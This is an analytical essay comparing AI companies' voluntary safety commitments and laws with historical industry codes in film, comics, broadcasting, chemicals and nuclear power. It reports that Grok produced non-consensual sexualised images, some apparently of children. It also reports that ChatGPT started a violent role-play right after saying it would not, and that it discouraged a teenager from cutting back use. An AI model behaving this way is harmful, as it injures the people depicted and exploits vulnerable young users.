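The federal Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement took effect in May 2026, four months after the scandal over sexualised pictures of real people made with xAI's chatbot Grok. OpenAI's usage policy forbids making such images, but it can't bind websites that host them or people who use another company's model, so even if OpenAI enforced its policy perfectly, many cases would remain for the law to cover.

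California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours. Anthropic's usage policy already required customers' chatbots to disclose that they were AI. The law added a right to sue for users harmed by a violation, whereas a parent can't sue an operator just for breaking Anthropic's policy.

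State laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mainly address severe risks and focus much less on content. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same date. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

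Europe legislated before it had a code. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final AI Act imposed binding duties on them. In July 2025, a month before those duties began to apply, the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the act. The act also requires developers to make AI-generated content detectable, and in November 2025 the Commission began work on a second code about marking and labelling it.

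The federal government has given American companies some help against state regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws but leave their child safety rules alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 seven months later.

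Trump then turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments because it sets deadlines and gives outsiders a role. But it is still voluntary, and auditors may hesitate to embarrass a company that chooses and pays them.

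Two weeks after the accord, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and aided suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

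A voluntary code gives little protection against suits like these. An attorney general can usually bring such a case under existing consumer protection law, without new legislation. A code can even help the state's case, because a company that publishes a promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers. A studio that broke the Production Code could lose its seal, but it was much harder to argue that a filmgoer had bought a ticket in reliance on the Code's rules.

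### Prevention, delay or a first draft

Even when legislation follows a voluntary code, the code may have benefited companies by delaying the law or supplying its text. The passage of a law therefore does not necessarily mean that the code failed.

There is little evidence so far that AI companies' voluntary commitments have prevented legislation. The United States still has no general federal law on AI, but Congress is slow to legislate on most things, so the pledges of 2023 may not be the reason. The main state bill that such commitments might have helped stop is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it four months after the Seoul promises, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

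California's rules on children and chatbots look more like a case of delay. In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed the stricter bill backed by Common Sense Media. OpenAI had recently introduced its parental controls. Together, the mild law and some voluntary measures may have reduced the demand for a stricter law, much as a code would in Maxwell's model. If so, the effect was brief. Common Sense was preparing a ballot measure within months, and the following year Newsom signed further limits on chatbots, including Adam's Law.

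In California's SB 53, a voluntary code served as a draft for legislation. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published one before California required it. Anthropic supported the bill. New York then amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it still writes the framework itself. This suits careful developers because competitors can no longer save money by publishing nothing. It also makes the companies' own idea of adequate precautions the legal starting point, which a legislature might otherwise have set higher.

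With audits, the law came first. Illinois mandated them in July 2026, and two months later the companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, with a deadline at least a year before the Illinois audits start. They may have expected to need auditors soon anyway. The accord could also help them argue that other states need not copy Illinois.

None of this establishes causation. The same events often lead to both pledges and laws. Adam Raine's death, for example, contributed to both OpenAI's parental controls and the bills that followed, so the controls could come shortly before a law without delaying or causing it. Prevention is also very hard to detect, because a bill that nobody wrote leaves no record. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened in the United States without the 2023 pledges. Laws might have come a year earlier, been stricter, or been much the same.

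Legislators' letters and early drafts of bills would be more useful evidence than the order of events, since they could show whether legislators dropped a clause because companies had already promised to do what it required. Researchers could also compare subjects on which companies made early promises with subjects on which they made none, but this comparison could mislead because companies probably make promises where they most expect a law.

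### The argument over self-regulation

In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Aram Gavoor (2026), a law professor at George Washington University, makes the most developed case for relying on the industry. He argues that Congress is slow and divided, policy changes with each president, and the states are producing conflicting rules. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it easier to challenge federal agencies, which can no longer expect judges to defer to their reading of a law. He therefore expects much of AI regulation in the near future to be self-regulation.

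Gavoor wants much more than separate usage policies. He favours industry organisations that write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violations, for instance by withdrawing a certificate that a company needs to sell its product. Antitrust law is the main obstacle, as the NAB discovered when its limits on commercials were challenged in court. The government could support such organisations by favouring companies that meet their standards when it buys AI. Congress could later turn the rules into a federal law that overrides conflicting or excessive state laws.

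A supportive article in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls Gavoor's plan about as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card" as politics allows. It quotes his observation that companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention. It also acknowledges that AI companies are used to competing, not collaborating, a serious difficulty if voluntary programmes work best when everybody joins.

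Linda Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took the opposite view soon after the White House commitments of 2023. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) wrote that a promise without penalties or a watchdog is a "handshake agreement" that companies will probably break. She based this on decades of watching technology companies ignore their own rules, and she objected that large companies had dominated the discussions while academics and civil society groups were largely absent. Griffin doesn't document specific broken promises, and Mozilla competes with some of the companies she criticises. But an industry that writes its own rules can leave out the people those rules are supposed to protect, and the comics publishers' hidden whip advertisements show how easily a new code can miss something obvious.

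Later events have strengthened her argument. Mark Thomas reports in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because it no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense while competitors raced ahead. Hollywood studios had the same difficulty with daring films in 1932. Thomas concludes that the AI industry should write binding rules under government supervision.

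His example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers that deal with the public must normally belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, and that Google's adopted this structure. By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering a similar body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). A year earlier, the same newspaper had published an article arguing that FINRA and similar bodies should be abolished because they exercise government powers without being accountable to voters.

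A body like FINRA would meet Griffin's demand for penalties, but it would not be voluntary. Google's support for one suggests that the company now expects binding rules and is negotiating over who will write them. If Congress let the federal rules override state laws, companies could replace the Illinois audits and New York's 72-hour deadline with requirements they had helped to draft.

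## How codes end and what replaces them

The film, comics and broadcasting codes each lost whatever had made companies obey them, and the industries then relied on age ratings, on each company's own standards, or on both. None of the big media codes ended by becoming binding rules under a federal body like FINRA, as AI companies' voluntary rules would if such a body took them over.

### Film, 1948 to 1968

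The PCA could punish a studio only while a few companies controlled the best theatres. The Supreme Court acted against that control in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* in May 1948 (Koppes gives the year as 1947). It upheld a ban on block booking, the practice of making theatres take a studio's films in packages, and told a lower court to reconsider whether the five biggest companies could keep their theatres. Paramount and RKO agreed to give theirs up, and the lower court ordered the other three to do the same, though Loew's did not finish until 1959.

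The studios were losing their audience too. As many as 90 million people a week had gone to the cinema during the Second World War, but attendance had halved by the mid-1950s as television spread. Koppes reports that foreign films, often franker than Hollywood's, rose from 19 percent of the major companies' features in 1946 to 43 percent in 1956. Families who wanted wholesome entertainment could now get it free at home, so studios had more reason to make films that broadcasters would not show.

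In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court gave films the constitutional protection it had refused them in 1915. New York had licensed *The Miracle*, Roberto Rossellini's short film about a peasant woman who believes the stranger who made her pregnant was Saint Joseph. After Catholic protests, the state withdrew the licence, calling the film "sacrilegious". The Court unanimously held that a state could not ban a film for that reason, but left open whether a clearly written law could ban obscene films. The ruling bound governments, so it did not directly affect the PCA. But it weakened the state censorship boards, and studios had accepted Breen's cuts partly to avoid worse ones from those boards.

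A year later, Otto Preminger showed that a Hollywood film could do well without a seal. His comedy *The Moon Is Blue* is about a young woman who talks cheerfully about her virginity and does not lose it. The PCA refused a seal because the film treated seduction as a joke, and the Legion of Decency condemned it. Preminger released it anyway through United Artists, which owned no theatres, and it was a hit. Many theatres had refused *The Outlaw* after it lost its seal, but by 1953 a good number of the theatres the studios had once owned belonged to independent owners, who had much less reason to turn away a popular film to uphold the studios' agreement.

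Koppes says *The Miracle* and *The Moon Is Blue* ended the era that began with the *Mutual* ruling, which is a fair description of the law and the market. But the Code itself lasted another 15 years, because most producers still wanted a seal and the industry kept changing the rules to keep those producers. In 1955 Preminger released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, again without a seal. A year later, the association allowed films about drug addiction.

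By the mid-1960s the association was making exceptions for individual films. It gave seals to *The Pawnbroker* (1965) despite its nudity and to *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* (1966) despite its swearing. Warner Brothers told theatres not to admit anyone under 18 to *Virginia Woolf* without a parent. The rewritten Code of September 1966 introduced the label "Suggested for Mature Audiences". Three months later, MGM released *Blow-Up* through a subsidiary after the PCA had refused it a seal. MGM was one of the largest studios, so its decision suggested that being refused a seal was no longer much of a threat.

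Two Supreme Court rulings in April 1968 gave the industry a reason to adopt full age ratings. In *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court let a state ban the sale to minors of magazines that adults could legally buy. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, it struck down a city's age classification of films as too vague, but suggested that a clearer one might survive. Film companies could now face a different age rule in every city, much as they had once faced different local censors. Their own ratings took effect on 1 November. G films were for everyone, M films were suggested for mature audiences, R films required a parent for anyone under 16, and X films excluded under-16s. Theatre owners agreed to check ages at the door.

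The industry could have adopted age restrictions much earlier. British theatres already restricted some films to adults in the 1930s, and American reformers sometimes urged Hollywood to copy them. Koppes explains that the big companies had borrowed heavily to build enormous theatres and needed everybody to buy a ticket. The Production Code stated that films were difficult to make for "only certain classes of people". By 1968 the studios no longer owned most of those theatres and the mass audience had turned to television, so excluding children from some films cost them much less revenue.

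### Comics and broadcasting

Comics publishers gradually gained a way to sell comics without the Comics Code seal. From the 1970s, specialist shops bought comics through their own distributors and could not return unsold copies. These shops had less reason than a family newsagent to worry about parents, and their customers were often adults. By the early 1980s, publishers could sell some titles only through these shops, where lacking a seal made little difference.

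Marvel stayed in the association for 30 years after its unapproved *Spider-Man* issues. It left in 2001, after the reviewers rejected an issue of *X-Force* for violence, and introduced its own age ratings. DC left in January 2011, and Archie, whose publisher had helped to found the association, announced its departure a day later. Archie had reportedly stopped submitting comics for review more than a year earlier. If so, the seal was still in use after the review behind it had stopped, and hardly anyone outside the business had noticed. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund now owns the seal.

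The NAB's codes ended much more abruptly, in January 1983. The antitrust case concerned only the advertising rules, so the association could have kept its programme standards. But running a code cost money and risked further lawsuits, and stations no longer had much need of one to impress the regulator. In 1981 the Federal Communications Commission had dropped its limits on radio advertising, and its new chairman, Mark Fowler, wanted to leave television to the market as well. The networks kept their own standards departments.

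| What weakened the code | Film | Comics | Broadcasting | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost gatekeeper | Studios gave up their theatres | Specialist shops bypassed wholesalers | Never had a strong one | Only for models people run themselves |
| Profitable defection | *The Moon Is Blue* | Marvel without the seal | Little part | Grok, briefly |
| Court ruling | *Paramount* and *Burstyn* | Little part | Antitrust case | None yet |
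| Vanished threat | State boards lost power | Public alarm faded | Deregulation | Threat still growing |

The order of events also mattered. Film lost its gatekeeper before the best-known defection, *The Moon Is Blue*, which would probably have played in far fewer theatres in 1938.

### Whether the same things could happen to AI policies

An AI company that runs its own model both makes the product and controls access to it, like a film studio that owns its theatres, but no court can easily separate the two roles. The closest equivalent to a specialist comics shop is an open-weight model on a home computer. People who can use one are already outside the developer's policy, but this doesn't force the developer to relax its rules for everyone else.

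A court might hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI was not ready to say so in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a higher court had ruled on the question. A ruling for AI companies would, much like *Burstyn*, limit what legislatures could require while leaving each company free to keep its own rules, though with less reason to keep the unpopular ones. The companies would risk an antitrust ruling like the one against the NAB mainly if they set up a shared standards body.

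The threat of legislation remains. Even President Trump's plan to override state AI laws would spare those on child safety, so rules that protect children are likely to be among the last that companies drop.

AI looks most like Hollywood in how companies defect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, marketed its chatbot Grok as less restricted than its competitors. In August 2025 it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual material. In late December, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. A user could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result appeared publicly underneath.

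The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is based on roughly a hundred pictures and is fairly imprecise. The total also doesn't show how many of the adults were real people who had not consented, but even a small fraction of it would mean a very large number of victims.

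xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users from editing real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such pictures in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

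Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January, and Britain brought a law against creating such images into force in early February. On 27 January Common Sense Media reported that Grok was unsafe for teenagers. Three American senators asked Apple and Google, the companies best placed to act as gatekeepers, to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Both companies kept the apps and took no other visible action, so the pressure had to come from governments.

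Preminger's defection loosened the Production Code, whereas xAI's defection with Grok led to stricter rules and new legal trouble for the company. The most likely reason for the difference is that *The Moon Is Blue* harmed nobody, while Grok's pictures had identifiable victims and many were illegal. SpaceX, which bought xAI that February, later signed the White House accord.

Sexual fiction for adults is a closer parallel to *The Moon Is Blue*, since a company can offer it without using anybody's photograph. Two months after xAI released its "spicy" setting, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI planned to allow erotica for verified adults. Competition may have influenced OpenAI, although Altman presented the plan as treating adults like adults. If such fiction proves profitable and stays legal, other companies will have a reason to offer it, provided they can keep children away from it.

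### Meta's use of "PG-13"

Age tiers let a company do that without banning the material for everyone. They also suit a chatbot better than they suited a 1930s cinema, because one model can give a child and an adult different answers at the same time, whereas a cinema that turned children away could be left with unsold seats. The main difficulty is determining a user's age.

In October 2025, two months after its guidelines on "romantic or sensual" chats with children leaked, Meta announced that Instagram accounts for teenagers would follow standards guided by the film rating PG-13. Its chatbots would also avoid giving teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film.

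The film trade association, now called the Motion Picture Association, said Meta had not consulted it, and later that month it demanded that Meta stop using the term. It argued that a board of parents watches each film before rating it, while Meta relied heavily on automated systems. It also argued that parents who lost faith in Meta's label might lose faith in the film ratings too. Meta replied that it had never claimed to have the association's certification and had only used a comparison that parents would understand.

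The association had commercial reasons to protect its trademark, and it had also learned from its experience with the X rating. It never registered X, introduced in 1968, as a trademark, so pornographers put it on their own films until the rating became useless for serious ones. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17, which it registered.

A bigger problem is that PG-13 was designed to rate films, not conversations. The industry created the rating in 1984, after parents complained about violence in *Gremlins* and *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, as a rough guide to how much violence, swearing and sex a film contains. A chatbot could harm a lonely 14-year-old by speaking the lines of a tender love scene from a PG-13 film as if it meant them. So the label would not clearly rule out the kind of conversation that had caused the scandal at Meta.

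### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI wrote rules aimed more directly at this problem for ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places users there automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The product uses the same app as the adult version but has different settings, instructions and classifiers. An OpenAI executive said the company wanted neither to talk down to teenagers nor to show them unsuitable material (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

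OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to suggest to users under 18 that it has personal feelings for them, or to engage in first-person sexual or violent role-play with them, even without graphic detail. It also tells the model to take extra care with subjects such as body image, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. They should also receive an alert if a conversation suggests serious danger.

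OpenAI's teen tier adds to its general bans, whereas Hollywood's ratings replaced the Code. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in late October to cut practical information about weapons for under-18s, at the same time as it introduced its limits on discussing past mass attacks.

Before testing the product, staff at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute wrote that separate versions for minors were the right idea in principle. They doubted that parental controls would help most families, because many parents don't understand them or never switch them on. Their later assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

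The testers had run about 2,000 prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August for an ordinary review. After the launch, they repeated them on similar accounts, finishing on 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had reviewed 390 mental health prompts in advance and chosen 201 that should lead ChatGPT to suggest outside help. The table shows how often ChatGPT gave various kinds of response to those 201 prompts.

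| Answer | Before launch, percent | After launch, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68 | 58 |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77 | 74 |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88 | 78 |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |

ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the cases that needed a referral, as the institute emphasises, but the older version missed nearly as many. The three-point difference amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and harder to dismiss, particularly on depression, where the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent. But clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound and sometimes better than before. In one sequence about an eating disorder,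 ChatGPT refused to help a supposed 13-year-old hide symptoms from her mother and repeatedly told her to see a doctor.

ChatGPT also refused every romantic or sexual role-play that the testers explicitly requested. It did worse on violence. In one case it said it would not act out a scene in which someone threatened to harm herself with a gun, then started the scene in the next sentence. It still talked about its own preferences, and it told a tester whose friends were worried about how much time the tester spent with it, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

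Parental controls were the weakest part. A teenager could leave Study Hours by deleting a few characters from a message, or avoid Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, testers spent between a few minutes and an hour explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Two alerts did arrive on an account that testers had used heavily for weeks. The institute concludes that alerts probably depend on a long history of worrying conversations.

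*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports another explanation from OpenAI, which says that alerts do not work until several hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that much of the testing took place too soon. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for three hours and others had not, but it doesn't give the numbers, so the dispute is hard to settle. The successful alerts fit both explanations, because an account with weeks of history has also been linked for weeks. The distinction may not matter much to a family, though, since OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment.

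The test of age estimation is less convincing. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days discussing middle school and saying they were 13. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. But OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks to decide, so the test may have stopped too early. Even so, a 13-year-old could spend up to two weeks with weaker protection.

OpenAI also says its larger-scale data shows that more hotline information reached under-18s during the period. That could mean better detection, more teenagers using ChatGPT or more of them in distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how well each feature works. The institute also has a possible conflict of interest, since its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it rates, though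 the institute claims full editorial independence.

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense says that parents who believed the announcements would greatly overestimate how much the new version differs from the old one. The evidence on parental alerts and study controls supports him well.

In August 2026, OpenAI published its own first evaluations dedicated to users under 18, alongside an update to GPT-5.6. It ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. The following month, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra kept to age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the subject. These evaluations don't necessarily conflict with Common Sense's results, because a model can get better at following OpenAI's rules for teenagers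 even if an alert never reaches a parent or a teenager is using an adult account.

### Why a conversation is harder to rate than a film

A film board can watch an entire film before rating it, and audiences then see the same film. No board could review every answer ChatGPT might give, and those answers can differ between accounts. When a tester used "gay" as an insult, ChatGPT joked back on one account and explained on another why the word could be disrespectful. A single rating for ChatGPT would have to cover both answers.

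The same answer can also be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A teenager making dinner may need to know how to sharpen a knife, but one tester asked about knives while posing as a 13-year-old who had just described cutting herself. A rater who saw only the last question would have no reason to worry. To judge the answer, the rater needs the whole conversation and perhaps several earlier ones.

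Rare failures are another difficulty. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously dangerous answer once in every 10,000 replies to teenagers. A test of 4,000 prompts would have only about a one-in-three chance of catching one, yet 10 million replies would include about 1,000. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on risky subjects, as the institute did, but they then learn little about how often an ordinary teenager gets such an answer.

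Chatbots, unlike films, also change after their release, so a fixed rating would quickly go out of date. The institute acknowledges that a new model could have caused some of the differences it found between before and after the launch. OpenAI had issued its GPT-5.6 update and the GPT-6 Astra system card by 3 September, well before the testing ended. On 7 October, the day the assessment appeared, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which has another section on users under 18.

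People disagree about what a good answer is, too. Common Sense counted a teenager's ability to leave Study Hours as a failure, while OpenAI told Axios that it had made the feature flexible on purpose after consulting teenagers and education experts. Film raters also disagree, but they can compare their decisions with more than half a century of earlier ones. The institute did not calculate how often its own raters agreed, which would have helped show how subjective its scores are.

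The video game industry faced a smaller version of this problem when players began talking to each other online. The ESRB could rate a game but couldn't know what players would say, so it added a notice that it did not rate online interactions. A chatbot company cannot exclude conversations in the same way because they are its product.

Repeated testing is more realistic than a single rating. Researchers could test chatbots regularly, as the Federal Trade Commission tested game shops. They could use a core set of prompts to measure change and a secret set that companies couldn't train for. They could also simulate whole conversations, as OpenAI does in some of its mental health tests.

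Someone would then have to act on the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute has rated Grok and Meta AI "unacceptable", Google's teen version of Gemini a "high" risk, and Claude a "moderate" risk. An Adults Only rating keeps a game off the major consoles, but no app store removes a chatbot because of a bad rating from Common Sense. More than three weeks after the institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, the company was still adding rules to the teen version.

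## Which rules last as safety norms

A rule can outlive the code that contained it if somebody still has a reason to apply it. In 1987, the broadcasting scholar Bruce Linton reported that after the NAB's codes ended, the television networks had kept parts of the code in their own standards departments, while local stations had lost more of it. The difference is roughly what one would expect, since the networks already employed editors to read scripts and a small station probably did not.

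The ban on advertising spirits lasted longer. American distillers agreed to stay off radio in 1936 and off television in 1948. The NAB codes also barred spirits advertisements, but the distillers kept their own ban for 13 years after the codes ended. In 1996, Seagram advertised whisky on a Texas television station. The distillers' association dropped the ban that November, complaining that brewers and winemakers could advertise freely. The big networks continued to refuse spirits advertisements. NBC agreed to accept them in December 2001 but reversed its decision three months later, after criticism from members of Congress and health groups. By about 2012, some late-night network programmes carried spirits advertisements.

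The ban was easy to check because anyone could recognise a whisky commercial. It also spared each distiller the cost of matching its competitors' advertising. But it didn't apply to beer and wine companies, which competed for the same drinkers.

### Campbell's five factors

In practical terms, Campbell's five factors for successful self-regulation raise these questions:

- **Industry incentives:** Does a company lose more by breaking the rule than by keeping it?
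- **Government's ability to regulate:** Could the government step in if the industry failed?
- **Measurable standards:** Can an outsider tell when somebody has broken the rule?
- **Public participation:** Do people outside the industry help to write or enforce it?
- **Industry structure:** How many companies have to comply, and how easily can a newcomer ignore them?

In 1999 Campbell applied the factors to internet privacy and predicted that self-regulation would probably not work. The European Union and many American states have since passed privacy laws, so the prediction has held up well.

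The table applies the factors to three rules for AI. The entries are judgements, and an expert on one of the subjects might change a few.

| Factor | No sexual material involving children | No help with biological weapons | No hateful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry incentives | Strong, since the rule costs almost no legitimate business | Strong, but strict filters annoy biologists who pay for the product | Mixed, since some customers want fewer limits |
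| Government's ability to regulate | Strong, since the material is a crime almost everywhere | Strong for weapons, weaker for general scientific information | Weak in the United States, stronger in Europe |
| Measurable standards | Good for known images, harder for fiction | Poor, since vaccine research can involve the same questions | Poor, since people disagree about what is hateful |
| Public participation | Strong, through child protection groups and hotlines | Limited, since few people have the expertise | Wide but divided |
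| Industry structure | A few large companies, plus open-weight models that anyone can alter | The same | The same, and a rival can advertise a less restricted chatbot |

By this reasoning, the rule on children should last longest and the rule on hateful content should change most. The future of the biological weapons rule is harder to predict. Companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but years without one would not show that their safeguards worked, because very few people try to make such weapons. The media codes offer little guidance, since no film or comic could have caused that much physical damage. The chemical and nuclear industries faced such dangers, and both tried to regulate themselves.

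### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies suffered when others had accidents. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

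The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could choose how, and using less office paper might count. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for failing to follow the programme, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no real enforcement behind it.

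In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this made members cleaner. They used the federal government's register of toxic emissions, which covered both members and non-members, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted emissions by how dangerous each chemical was, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules, which is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, and added the results. A plant that released 2 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score 2 + 1 = 3. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in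 the same branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

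Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, and non-members improved as well as members. The public register, which began in 1987, may have embarrassed both groups into acting. An association that looked only at its own members could have taken their improvement as proof of success.

King and Lenox suggested that dirty firms had a reason to join because membership made them look like clean ones. They concluded that a code needs explicit sanctions, probably applied by informed outsiders. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

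Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in 2005, which let researchers test part of that advice. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit, but this is a less likely explanation for the emissions result. An outside certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without making the company reduce it much.

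### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry gave its inspectors much more leverage. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A federal inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, described how INPO worked in about 2010 because it was considering INPO as a model for the oil industry.

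INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote a report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how staff handled mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because a badly run plant can still meet every item on one.

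INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO named only the plants with a 1. It kept the grades from the public, but the industry's insurance company could see them and charged better plants lower premiums. The insurer also expected its customers to belong to INPO, so a utility that left risked losing its insurance.

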